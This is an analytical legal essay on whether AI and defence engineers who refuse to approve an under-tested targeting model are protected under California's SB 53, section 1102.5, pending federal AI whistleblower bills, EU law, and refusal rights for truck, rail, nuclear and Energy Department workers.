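### When the test results are classified

Suppose the engineer's 2,000 scenarios use footage from secret drone missions. A statement that the model confuses buses with missile launchers in smoke might well be classified, because an enemy could exploit it. The number of scenarios her team has run, 300 of the 2,000, is less likely to be classified. She would therefore have a better chance in court if her claim depended on that number than if she had to prove that the model was dangerous, as Schwartz had to prove that TRW's software fell short of the company's claims.

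The privilege could still defeat her claim. The company might argue that the 300 scenarios covered every important condition and that the other 1,700 repeated them. If it could prove this only with classified footage, the judge might dismiss the claim because the company could not properly defend itself. That defence would matter less under a rule that required finishing the agreed test plan before sign-off, because the court could ignore what the scenarios contained.

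When she refuses, she could prepare for this by writing to her manager in terms that a security officer has confirmed are unclassified, giving the number of tests planned, the number run and the instruction to sign. The detailed results should stay on the classified system, where an inspector general can find them. Schwartz's dispute depended partly on an August 1997 meeting that nobody had recorded, and a short, dated message would at least spare the engineer that argument.

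## Whistleblower laws written for AI in California, Congress and the European Union

Schwartz had to fit her complaint about missile software into a general law on fraud. California and the European Union have now enacted whistleblower laws written for AI staff, and Congress is considering several proposals. Lawmakers wrote these measures mainly to expose hidden risks, so they protect reporting much better than refusal. An older, more general California statute protects refusal, and an engineer there may be able to use both state laws together.

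Demand for such laws grew after a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of equity at risk and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn". They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The engineer with 1,700 untested scenarios has the same problem.

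### What SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest AI companies that supply the military probably exceed this threshold, but a small firm that makes only target-recognition software probably does not.

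The act gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. These employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague in the same kind of role who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk".

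An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because other employees can still report breaches of the act under California's general whistleblower law, although they cannot use the clause on danger.

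That clause would rarely help someone working on military AI anyway. A risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or acting without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder. If the engineer's model got 20 of 2,000 targets wrong, those would be 20 separate incidents, and few of them would hurt more than 50 people. An analyst checks each target, so the company could say a human was overseeing the model. Even a large strike by a fully autonomous weapon might not count, because the act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and a mistaken attack is not always unlawful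 under the law of war. She would have a better case if she reported a civilian danger in the same model, such as an ability to help someone make a nerve agent.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the person who reported on its investigation every month, which is too late for an engineer whose model will be released within days. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses.

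An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the contributing-factor test. A judge can order temporary relief once the employee shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Murray's case against UBS lasted almost fourteen years, so an early order that keeps an employee in her job could help her more than money awarded later.

### Combining SB 53 with the right to refuse

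*CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) covers employees in every industry. Subdivision (c) forbids employers to retaliate against them for "refusing to participate in an activity that would result in a violation" of a state or federal statute, rule or regulation. SB 53 does not mention refusal, but it expressly leaves this section intact.

The two might combine in a slightly different example, where the engineer works in California for a large frontier developer. The company has promised in its published safety framework that, before any customer gets a new model, staff will finish 200 tests of whether it can carry out cyberattacks on its own. Her team has run 30 when her manager tells her to sign off.

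SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and "comply with" such a framework, and a company that does not can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Giving a customer the model after 30 tests would breach the framework and therefore the act. Because her signature would help bring about that breach, section 1102.5(c) would forbid the company to punish her for refusing to sign. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, but each step follows from the wording.

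The company's best reply is that its framework is its own document, not a law. It could cite the California Court of Appeal's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019). Patrick Nejadian, a county health official, refused to approve septic systems for people rebuilding after a wildfire, and said his director had told him to disregard parts of the code and approve them. A jury awarded him almost $300,000 on this claim and a related one. The court reversed, partly because some of the rules he relied on were county guidelines, and the law does not protect a refusal to breach guidelines. The AI engineer is in a better position because SB 53 obliges her company to follow its framework. She would be refusing to help break that statute, and the framework would show what SB 53 required of the company.

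The court in *Nejadian* held that a refusal is protected only if the activity would actually have broken the law, and that a judge decides whether it would have. California law is more lenient about mistaken reports. CDF Labor Law (2025), a law firm, describes an appeal ruling in favour of an employee who had misunderstood the Equal Pay Act but had reasonable cause to think he was reporting a breach of it. An engineer who misreads her company's framework may therefore be protected for reporting her concern but not for refusing to release the model.

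The company may also have promised less in its framework than she thought. A judge would struggle to enforce a promise of "appropriate testing". The company can also change the framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It could apparently cut the 200 tests to 30 on Thursday and release the model on Friday, before publishing the change. If the framework requires the tests only before "deployment", the company might say that it has not deployed the model, because SB 53's definition excludes giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation.

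SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. A company might argue that its delivery date overrides the 170 unfinished tests. The word "strictly" weakens this argument, because the company could have met both obligations by starting earlier or assigning more staff. A contract that required delivery even if the tests were unfinished would be a clearer conflict. The duty to follow the framework would then no longer apply, and the engineer would have no unlawful act to refuse. Read literally, though, the exception covers only contracts with the government itself. A company that holds one of the direct contracts of July 2025 could invoke it, but the engineer's company, which supplies a prime contractor, could not.

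All this protects her in a dispute over cyberattack tests, but probably not in one over the original 2,000 scenarios, because a framework under SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, and failing to recognise a bus in smoke is not one of them.

Section 1102.5(c) also covers federal law, so if her manager told her to record the 1,700 missing scenarios as passed, she could refuse today, without waiting for Congress to pass the contractor bill. The California wording is also broader than the bill's in one respect. The bill applies if the order would require the employee herself to break a rule, while section 1102.5(c) applies if the activity would result in a violation, apparently by anyone. However, her protection depends on where she works, because state employment laws passed after the United States took over jurisdiction do not apply on some military bases and other federal land.

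### A contractor's employee under pressure from the Army

Aaron Killgore used the same statute after the Army Reserve pressed his employer, SpecPro, a contractor preparing an environmental assessment of a helicopter landing site in Texas in 2017. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022), the Army's project leader gave the team three months for work that often took nine to eighteen. She also told the team to leave out more than a decade of earlier helicopter training at the site and to keep no written record of the issue.

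Killgore said he warned both the Army's project leader and his own supervisor that this would break federal environmental law. His supervisor told him to "do what the client asked" and said the company wanted its contract renewed. In June the project leader complained about Killgore at a meeting with his managers, and SpecPro fired him that afternoon.

A trial judge rejected his claims, but the Ninth Circuit revived the one about his reports. It held that telling his supervisor was enough, even if reporting was part of his job, and that his warning to the Army official also counted, even if the official was responsible for the problem. This is better for the engineer than section 4701, under which her company could argue that she told the wrong person.

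Killgore's refusal claim failed because he had not refused. He kept working on the document until his last day and testified that SpecPro fired him before he had the chance to refuse. The court also agreed that concern about meeting a deadline is not protected by itself. Killgore's complaint about the three months counted only because he tied it to a report that he thought would be unlawfully incomplete. If an engineer writes "we need more time" and carries on testing, the law probably protects her neither for the message nor for refusing. She would probably have a stronger claim if she said plainly that she will not sign and named the law that signing would break.

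### What AI companies promise their staff

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it promises not to retaliate against staff who in good faith report suspected breaches of the law or company policy. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to provide an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

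These promises are a clear improvement on OpenAI's old exit terms. But an at-will employee often cannot enforce a company policy as a contract, and neither document gave staff a right to decline work on a release. A policy against retaliation also does not establish why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

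### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025; the House version is H.R. 3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who make either of two types of report.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

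The bill would protect the engineer's message much better than SB 53 does. It sets no minimum number of deaths, does not exclude lawful federal activity, and covers companies of every size. She could report to her manager, a regulator or Congress. If her company punished her, she could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it made no final decision within 180 days, take the case to a jury. The contributing-factor test would apply. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

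The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a weakness, because the engineer's company could say that leaving the remaining tests to the military was an appropriate response. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the phrase, because a worker would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns, and a research group on AI risk. They also point out that the only breaches of law the bill covers are federal ones, so someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would also need to identify a danger or a federal violation.

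The bill protects people who provide information or assist an investigation, and it does not protect refusal. Gitau and colleagues propose a clause that would. Its wording differs from the existing and pending laws in ways that could decide a case:

| Provision | Status in early December 2026 | Whose breach of the law counts? | Does the text accept a reasonable belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5(c) | In force | Apparently anyone's | No |
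| Federal contractor bill | Awaiting the Senate | The employee's own | It does not say so |
| Amendment by Gitau and colleagues | Proposal | The employee's own | Yes |

With the amendment, an engineer who made an honest mistake about the law would keep her protection. She would still need a law to point to, and a company that accurately records 300 scenarios breaks none. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests counting a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols as an AI violation, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. This would come closer to solving the problem. If the 2,000 scenarios were in the company's safety protocol, the engineer could report the shortfall without proving that the model was dangerous. A right to refuse based on the same definition would give her most of what she needs. But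 a company could protect itself by promising fewer tests, as it already can under SB 53.

Gitau and colleagues propose other amendments that would matter to people who test military models. Under the current bill, an outside evaluator who examines a model for an AI company but works for someone else has no protection against the AI company. The bill also does not mention equity, which makes up 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures. An engineer who could lose equity worth half her income might stay silent even if the law guaranteed her double her lost salary. The amendments would also copy a California rule that presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act, and would let staff go public in limited circumstances, though not with classified information.

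The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, places it in the Senate's labour committee and lists no hearings or amendments. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December 2026.

### The House draft and the future of California's law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section borrows heavily from S. 1792, but it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and leaves out that bill's reference to danger.

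The draft may still protect both reports of danger and refusals through a cross-reference. It also protects any "lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil-service statute. One covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, and the other includes the right to refuse unlawful orders, which Congress widened after Rainey's case. The draft's awkward phrase "carrying out such conduct with respect to" a supervisor makes it hard to say whether the drafters meant to give private AI staff a right to refuse, though one more sentence would settle this. A court might accept that refusing a supervisor's order fits those words, or it might decide that Congress would not create a new right so obscurely.

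The same draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This federal override, known as pre-emption, could remove SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework. It would not affect section 1102.5, because the draft exempts state laws of general application. But the engineer's argument depends on both provisions, because a right to refuse unlawful releases is of little use if no law makes the release unlawful. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

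The effect would depend on what Congress put in SB 53's place. The draft has its own rules on safety frameworks and would require outside auditors to check whether large developers follow them. If those rules made following the framework a federal duty, an engineer in California could rely on that duty instead, since section 1102.5(c) covers federal statutes.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing broader legislation that would make AI companies demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty to take reasonable precautions could help the engineer more than another whistleblower clause. She could argue that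 releasing a targeting model after 15 per cent of its planned tests breached the duty, and that California law therefore let her refuse. She would be taking a risk, because a judge would decide afterwards what was reasonable.

Congress had apparently enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, so SB 53 still applied. President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

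### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the same conduct also broke a law it already covered, such as one on product safety or data protection. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI in November 2025, so for more than eight months staff who used it lacked full protection.

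The directive is more generous than the American laws in several ways. It covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it acted for another, justified reason. She may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger. But the directive protects reporting, so a worker who refuses a task has to rely on her country's ordinary dismissal law.

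Military work falls largely outside these rules. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that a company supplies exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the company is private. If the engineer worked in Berlin on a model built only to identify military targets, skipping 1,700 scenarios would not breach the AI Act, so she would have nothing to report under it. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place and excludes reports about defence procurement unless EU law specifically covers them.

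The position is different if the company also sells the underlying model to civilian customers. The military exclusion refers to AI systems, while the AI Act places separate duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including evaluating them for serious risks. An army's order for a special version probably does not release the company from those duties, so an engineer in Paris could report that her company had skipped a required evaluation of the general model to meet a military deadline, but she could not use the same law to report that nobody had tested the army's version in smoke.

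## Truck drivers and nuclear workers who may refuse unsafe work

The laws written for AI staff contain almost nothing about refusing a task, but several older industries have rules that protect workers who refuse. A truck driver may refuse to drive a vehicle with bad brakes, and a worker at a nuclear weapons laboratory may refuse a job that could seriously injure people outside the site. These rights come with conditions, and most of the rights arose from dangers that a worker could see, hear or feel.

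### The general workplace rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers most private employers, including AI companies. It lets workers complain and ask for an inspection, but its text does not give them a right to refuse work. The Department of Labor added that right by regulation, and a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

At Whirlpool's household appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried parts. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto the screen to clear it. Several had fallen partly through, so the company began fitting stronger mesh. On 28 June 1974, before it had finished, a worker fell through the old mesh and died. The company then forbade anyone to stand on the screen or its frame.

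Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, showed their managers where the screen was still dangerous and were unhappy with the response. On 9 July they asked the plant's safety director how to reach OSHA. He gave them the details but said they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. The following night their foreman told them to do their usual work on a section of old mesh, apparently in breach of the company's new rule. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

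The regulation protects a refusal to do unsafe work only if the worker acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in his place would also have to see a real danger of death or serious injury, and too little time to remove it through the usual inspections and court orders. Where possible, the worker must first have asked his employer to fix the problem. The trial court found that Deemer and Cornwell met this test when they refused to work twelve days after a colleague had died.

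Official enforcement would have been far too slow for them. The Labor Department cited Whirlpool over the screen and proposed a $600 penalty, but nearly five years passed before a review commission upheld the citation and gave the company six more months to correct the hazard.

A worker who lawfully refuses a task might keep his job but still lose wages. Congress had rejected a "strike with pay" clause while drafting the Act, and Whirlpool argued that the regulation brought it back. The Court disagreed because the regulation does not require employers to pay workers who refuse a task. It only bars employers from treating them worse than others in a similar position. The reprimands clearly violated this rule, but the Court left the trial court to decide whether withholding six hours' pay did too. An employer may also discipline or dismiss a worker if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably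 in refusing.

This rule would not cover the engineer who declines to sign off on a model after 300 of 2,000 test scenarios. The Court described it as a way for employees to avoid grave dangers "to their own safety", and her model endangers other people. Federal labour law separately protects employees who stop work together over hazards in their own workplace. But if her whole team refused on behalf of bus passengers abroad, the team would struggle to describe the refusal as a dispute over working conditions.

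### Two reasons to refuse to drive

Truck drivers have a broader right, which takes account of the danger to others on the road. Under 49 U.S.C. § 31105, an employer may not punish a driver for refusing to operate a vehicle if driving it would violate a federal safety rule, or if its hazardous condition gives the driver a "reasonable apprehension of serious injury" to himself or other people.

The first ground requires an actual violation, so it does not protect a driver who sincerely misreads a rule. Many trucking rules, however, are precise enough to make a violation easy to show. For example, a driver hauling goods may generally drive for no more than 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, so a dispatcher who tells him to start a twelfth is asking him to break the rule.

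Another rule forbids a driver to set off unless he is satisfied that the brakes, steering, tyres and other listed parts are in good working order. If his dispatcher orders him out before he has checked them, driving would break that rule even if the brakes turned out to be perfect, so he does not have to prove that the truck is dangerous. The engineer also does not know whether her model is safe, but no rule requires her to be satisfied that it is before it is released.

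The second ground helps a driver who can identify a hazard but not a broken rule. It applies only if a reasonable person in his position would see a real danger of accident or injury, and if he has asked his employer to correct the condition without success. A Department of Labor digest describes a driver who lost his case although he may have sincerely believed that his vehicle was dangerous. Others had driven it afterwards and did not share his concerns. The judge also considered whether the employer had investigated the hazard, found the vehicle safe and told the driver so. That factor comes from a 1984 nuclear case, *Pensyl v. Catalytic*.

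The employer's investigation would be a useful test for software too. If the engineer's manager had to look into her concern before he could discipline her, the obvious way would be to run some of the missing scenarios. The experience of later users would be much weaker evidence than it is for trucks, because a driver usually notices bad brakes within a few miles, but analysts could use a targeting model for months without noticing an error it makes once in 200 images.

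### The driver who left his trailer

The trucking law protects a driver who "refuses to operate" a vehicle, and one case depended on what those words mean. In January 2009, Alphonse Maddin was hauling cargo through Illinois for TransAm Trucking when the brakes on his trailer froze, according to Justia's *Transam Trucking v. Administrative Review Bd* (2016). He reported the problem and waited several hours for a repair truck. According to a legal commentary Frankel co-wrote, the heater in Maddin's cab was also broken, and he began to go numb. TransAm told him to keep waiting or to drag the trailer. He unhitched it and drove off, and the company fired him about a week later.

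In *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), two of the three Tenth Circuit judges sided with Maddin. They thought "operate" could mean more than driving, and they accepted the Labor Department's view that he had refused to operate the truck and trailer the way TransAm wanted. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. He reasoned that the law protects a driver who refuses to operate his vehicle, and that Maddin had instead operated his against orders. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *This Is How Neil Gorsuch Thinks* quotes him describing the wait for help as "a legal if unpleasant option".

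Gorsuch's reading is closer to the words' ordinary meaning, but it gives odd results. A driver who refused to drag the trailer would be protected while he sat in the freezing cab, but would lose that protection once he drove somewhere warm. Posner, in *Gorsuch’s bizarre “frozen trucker” opinion*, notes that Maddin was in serious danger of hypothermia and that he came back to meet the repairman. The commentary site Above the Law is more favorable to the dissent, pointing out that appeal judges could not reopen the facts and had to decide only what the statute required.

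A court might well choose Gorsuch's reading today. The majority relied on a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best.

The law's wording would matter to an engineer who does only part of what her manager asks. She might deliver the model with target identification switched off, or sign the form after crossing out "fully tested". If the law protected only "refusing to release" a model, Gorsuch's approach would not protect her, because she did release one. Yet releasing it this way may be her most helpful option, since the customer gets the parts that work.

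Maddin got his job back with lost pay. A Labor Department judge ruled for him in January 2013, the Department's review board upheld that ruling in November 2014, and the appeals court did the same in 2016, more than seven years after his dismissal. The statute lets OSHA order an employer to take a driver back while the employer contests its findings, but only if OSHA upholds the driver's complaint.

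### Railway inspectors

The federal railway safety law protects an employee responsible for inspecting or repairing track, structures or safety equipment who refuses to authorise their use because she believes they are hazardous. This is closer to the engineer's refusal to sign than anything in the trucking law, because she and the engineer both decide whether other people may rely on something.

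The conditions are as strict as those in *Whirlpool*. The inspector must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person would have to conclude that there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and that there was too little time to remove it without her refusal. Where possible, she must also tell the railway about the hazard and say that she will not authorise the equipment. An inspector who finds a broken rail ten minutes before a train is due can meet these conditions, but the engineer could not easily show that the danger from 1,700 unfinished scenarios was imminent.

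### Refusing an unlawful practice at a nuclear plant

The nuclear law, section 5851 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code (*Employee protection*), covers nuclear plants, their suppliers and the Energy Department's contractors. It protects an employee who refuses to take part in a practice that federal nuclear law makes unlawful, whether or not the danger is imminent, provided that she has "identified the alleged illegality to the employer". Saying "this is unsafe" may not be enough, so she should explain what makes the practice illegal.

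This right is useful because nuclear law contains many testing rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant's owner to identify every test needed to show that safety equipment will work, and to carry out those tests under written procedures. If a manager told an engineer to approve an emergency cooling pump after 300 of its 2,000 required tests, she could cite the rule and refuse, without having to show that the pump was likely to fail. The same rules require quality-assurance staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule pressures. This protects the role itself, as a similar protection does for engineers who certify aircraft.

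The section is less clear about whether it protects an employee who is honestly mistaken. The phrase "alleged illegality" suggests that a reasonable belief might be enough, while "made unlawful" suggests that the practice must actually be illegal. The section is more generous than the pending bill on defence contractors in that the employee does not have to show that she herself would be breaking the law.

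An employee punished for refusing can complain to OSHA, and if the Labor Department has not decided within a year, she can generally take her case to federal court. But she may have no claim if she did not give her manager a legal reason when she refused.

### The Energy Department's rule for weapons laboratories

The Energy Department owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, but contractors run them. As the Department's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) explains, the main federal whistleblower statute protected only government employees, so in 1992 the Department made its own rule, known as Part 708, for contractors' staff.

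Part 708 comes closest of these provisions to a right to refuse an inadequately tested release. Its current text, *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (eCFR, 2019), protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity because they believe it would violate a federal health or safety law, or because they have a reasonable fear of serious injury to themselves, other employees or "members of the public".

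A worker's fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same position would see a substantial risk of a serious accident, injury or harm to health. It is also reasonable if the job has not given the worker the training or skills to do the task safely. The text does not require the danger to be imminent.

The rule covers contractors and subcontractors whose work is directly related to activities at the Department's sites, and these could include an AI company. Suppose an AI company supplies Los Alamos with a model that controls the ventilation in a building where staff handle plutonium, and the company has run only 300 of 2,000 planned tests. To refuse to release the model, an engineer at the company would need evidence of a substantial risk, but she wouldn't have to name a law that the release would break. She would have a good case if nobody had tested what the model does when a sensor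 fails, and a weaker one if her team had picked the 300 tests at random and the model had passed them all.

The procedure is stricter. She may refuse only after she has asked her employer to correct the violation or remove the danger and the employer has declined. Within 30 days of refusing, she must report the problem and her reasons to her employer, a responsible official or a member of Congress. She has 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint. Part 708 uses the contributing-factor test, although its definition of retaliation uses but-for language.

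### How well the rule works

Nobody appears to publish a count of how many workers have won under Part 708, or of how many won after refusing a task. The best evidence is in *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, which examined 87 case files from 2009 to 2014. In a sample of 30 complete files, 22 workers seemed to have no lawyer, while lawyers had written 26 of the contractors' responses. The Energy Department often reimbursed the contractor's legal costs, at least provisionally. Judges dismissed several cases because the worker had missed the 90-day limit.

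In one case, a worker complained that the contractor he worked for had let people change classified drawings of nuclear weapons without an approved change notice. The Department dismissed his complaint, finding that even if his facts were right, he could not plausibly claim to have disclosed a serious breach. Its own inspector general later confirmed that the contractor had done what he said. An AI engineer who objected that a colleague had altered a model after testing might find it just as hard to explain why this mattered.

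A worker who wins may also be unable to collect. In the 1990s the Department awarded a worker $300,000 for retaliation, and he sued to make it enforce the award. A federal judge ruled in 1998 that the Department had no duty to do so, and called Part 708 "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". The Department rewrote Part 708 the next year. It can withhold money from a contractor that ignores an order, or end its contract, but the worker still cannot compel it to do either.

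A laboratory worker who reports a danger now has a better option in section 4712 of Title 41, a pilot scheme when GAO reported that Congress made permanent later in 2016. It gives her three years to complain, and a court will enforce the resulting orders. But like section 4701, it does not protect refusal, and she generally cannot use both routes for the same facts. An engineer who reports a problem and then refuses to release the model may have to choose between a strong claim about her report and a weak one about her refusal.

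GAO also found that many staff feared retaliation. At four of the five sites where independent reviewers ran surveys, 30 to 40 per cent of contractor employees who responded did not agree that management refused to tolerate retaliation. Contractors' own surveys had more favourable results, but some had response rates of about 5 per cent, which contractor officials partly attributed to worries about anonymity. When workers took their concerns to the Energy Department instead, the department often referred those concerns back to the contractor, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*.

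Sandra Black had run the employee concerns programme at the contractor Savannah River Nuclear Solutions. *GAO Report Confirms DOE Has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes the retaliation she says she suffered for cooperating with GAO's auditors. If her account is right, even the person whose job was to receive complaints faced retaliation.

The Department has changed some of this. In twenty years it had formally penalised contractors for retaliation only twice, and in 2013 it had decided that it lacked some of the power to do so. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), a web page that tracks the response to the report, records that a January 2017 rule confirmed the Department's power to fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. In 2019 the Department revised its procedures for handling employees' concerns. By fiscal year 2025 it had also reviewed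 safety surveys at several sites, but GAO still classed its own recommendation for regular independent checks as only partly addressed.

Part 708 may not last. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made it expire after one year unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The Department called the change uncontroversial and said it was carrying out a presidential order to attach expiry dates to energy regulations. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that critics objected and that the Department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it would have taken effect. An identical proposal was still pending, with no date for a decision. If Part 708 lapsed, laboratory staff could still use section 5851 to refuse unlawful nuclear work, but they would lose the right to refuse work that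 they fear could harm the public.

### How many complaints succeed

Part 708 complaints go to the Energy Department, but OSHA publishes results for the other four laws. These are its totals for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| Law | Complaints decided | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General workplace safety | 12,957 | 105 (0.8%) | 3,443 (27%) | 6,966 (54%) | 2,443 (19%) |
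| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 (1.4%) | 436 (22%) | 1,226 (63%) | 257 (13%) |
| Railways | 1,318 | 20 (1.5%) | 168 (13%) | 895 (68%) | 235 (18%) |
| Nuclear | 159 | 2 (1.3%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 23 (14%) |

The figures cover every kind of retaliation complaint and do not separate out workers who refused a task. They also make the system look a little worse than it is. A settlement can bring a worker money or a job, and OSHA counts it as a positive outcome. Including settlements raises the success rate for trucking to about a quarter. Workers whose complaints OSHA dismisses under the trucking, railway or nuclear law can still ask for a hearing and win, but the table would count them as losses. Some dismissed complaints were presumably late or weak.

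Even so, an engineer with a similar right should expect to negotiate a settlement rather than wait for OSHA to rule in her favor. The nuclear figures are too small to support a firm conclusion, since one more finding for a worker would have raised the total by half.

The agency handling these complaints may also change. Under a 2027 budget proposal described on the legal news site JD Supra, OSHA would keep complaints under the general workplace law and about two-thirds of its whistleblower staff. Another Labor Department office would take over the rest.

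### What would carry over to software

Truck drivers and laboratory staff may already refuse work that could endanger strangers, so Congress would have precedent for letting an engineer refuse work that could endanger soldiers or civilians. The duty to ask for a correction first would also be easy to apply to engineers. An engineer could ask her manager in writing to run the smoke scenarios before release, and his reply would be useful evidence if he later dismissed her.

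The requirement of imminent danger is much harder to transfer. Protection under both the general workplace rule and the railway law depends on whether someone could get hurt before anyone else can step in. Months may pass between the engineer's signature and a mistaken strike, and her company could argue that military tests and an analyst's decision in between each gave somebody a chance to prevent the strike. For software, it would make more sense to ask whether anybody could act before delivery, because the supplier may be unable to alter or withdraw the model afterwards.

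Tribunals would also find it harder to decide whether her fear was reasonable. Most people can follow an argument about frozen brakes, and a mechanic can usually examine the brakes later. But two competent evaluators could look at the same 300 passes and disagree about whether to sign, and the judge might need expert witnesses and secret footage to choose between them.

A refusal also reduces the danger less when the product is software. A truck with bad brakes harms nobody while it is parked, and the next driver has a strong reason to check the brakes because he will be in the truck. If an engineer refuses to approve a model's release, a colleague can approve it within minutes, at no risk to himself.

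## Boeing engineers who certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to certify work on the agency's behalf. Employees without this authority can't sign in their place, so a manager whose engineer refuses to sign can't always ask someone else in the office. Since 2020, federal law has forbidden supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with these authorised employees. Truck drivers and laboratory staff can claim protection once they have refused a task, but Congress wrote the aviation law to shield the person who signs from pressure, whether or not she ever refuses or complains.

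### Working for Boeing and signing for the FAA

The FAA has too few staff to check every drawing and test. Since 2009, its Organization Designation Authorization programme has let approved companies set up units of employees to do specified tasks for the agency. These employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. Where the FAA allows it, they also issue the airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery.

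Boeing has more than 1,000 engineers who certify aircraft, known as unit members, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report ordered by Congress and written by outside and government experts. Boeing pays them, but while they perform an FAA task they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

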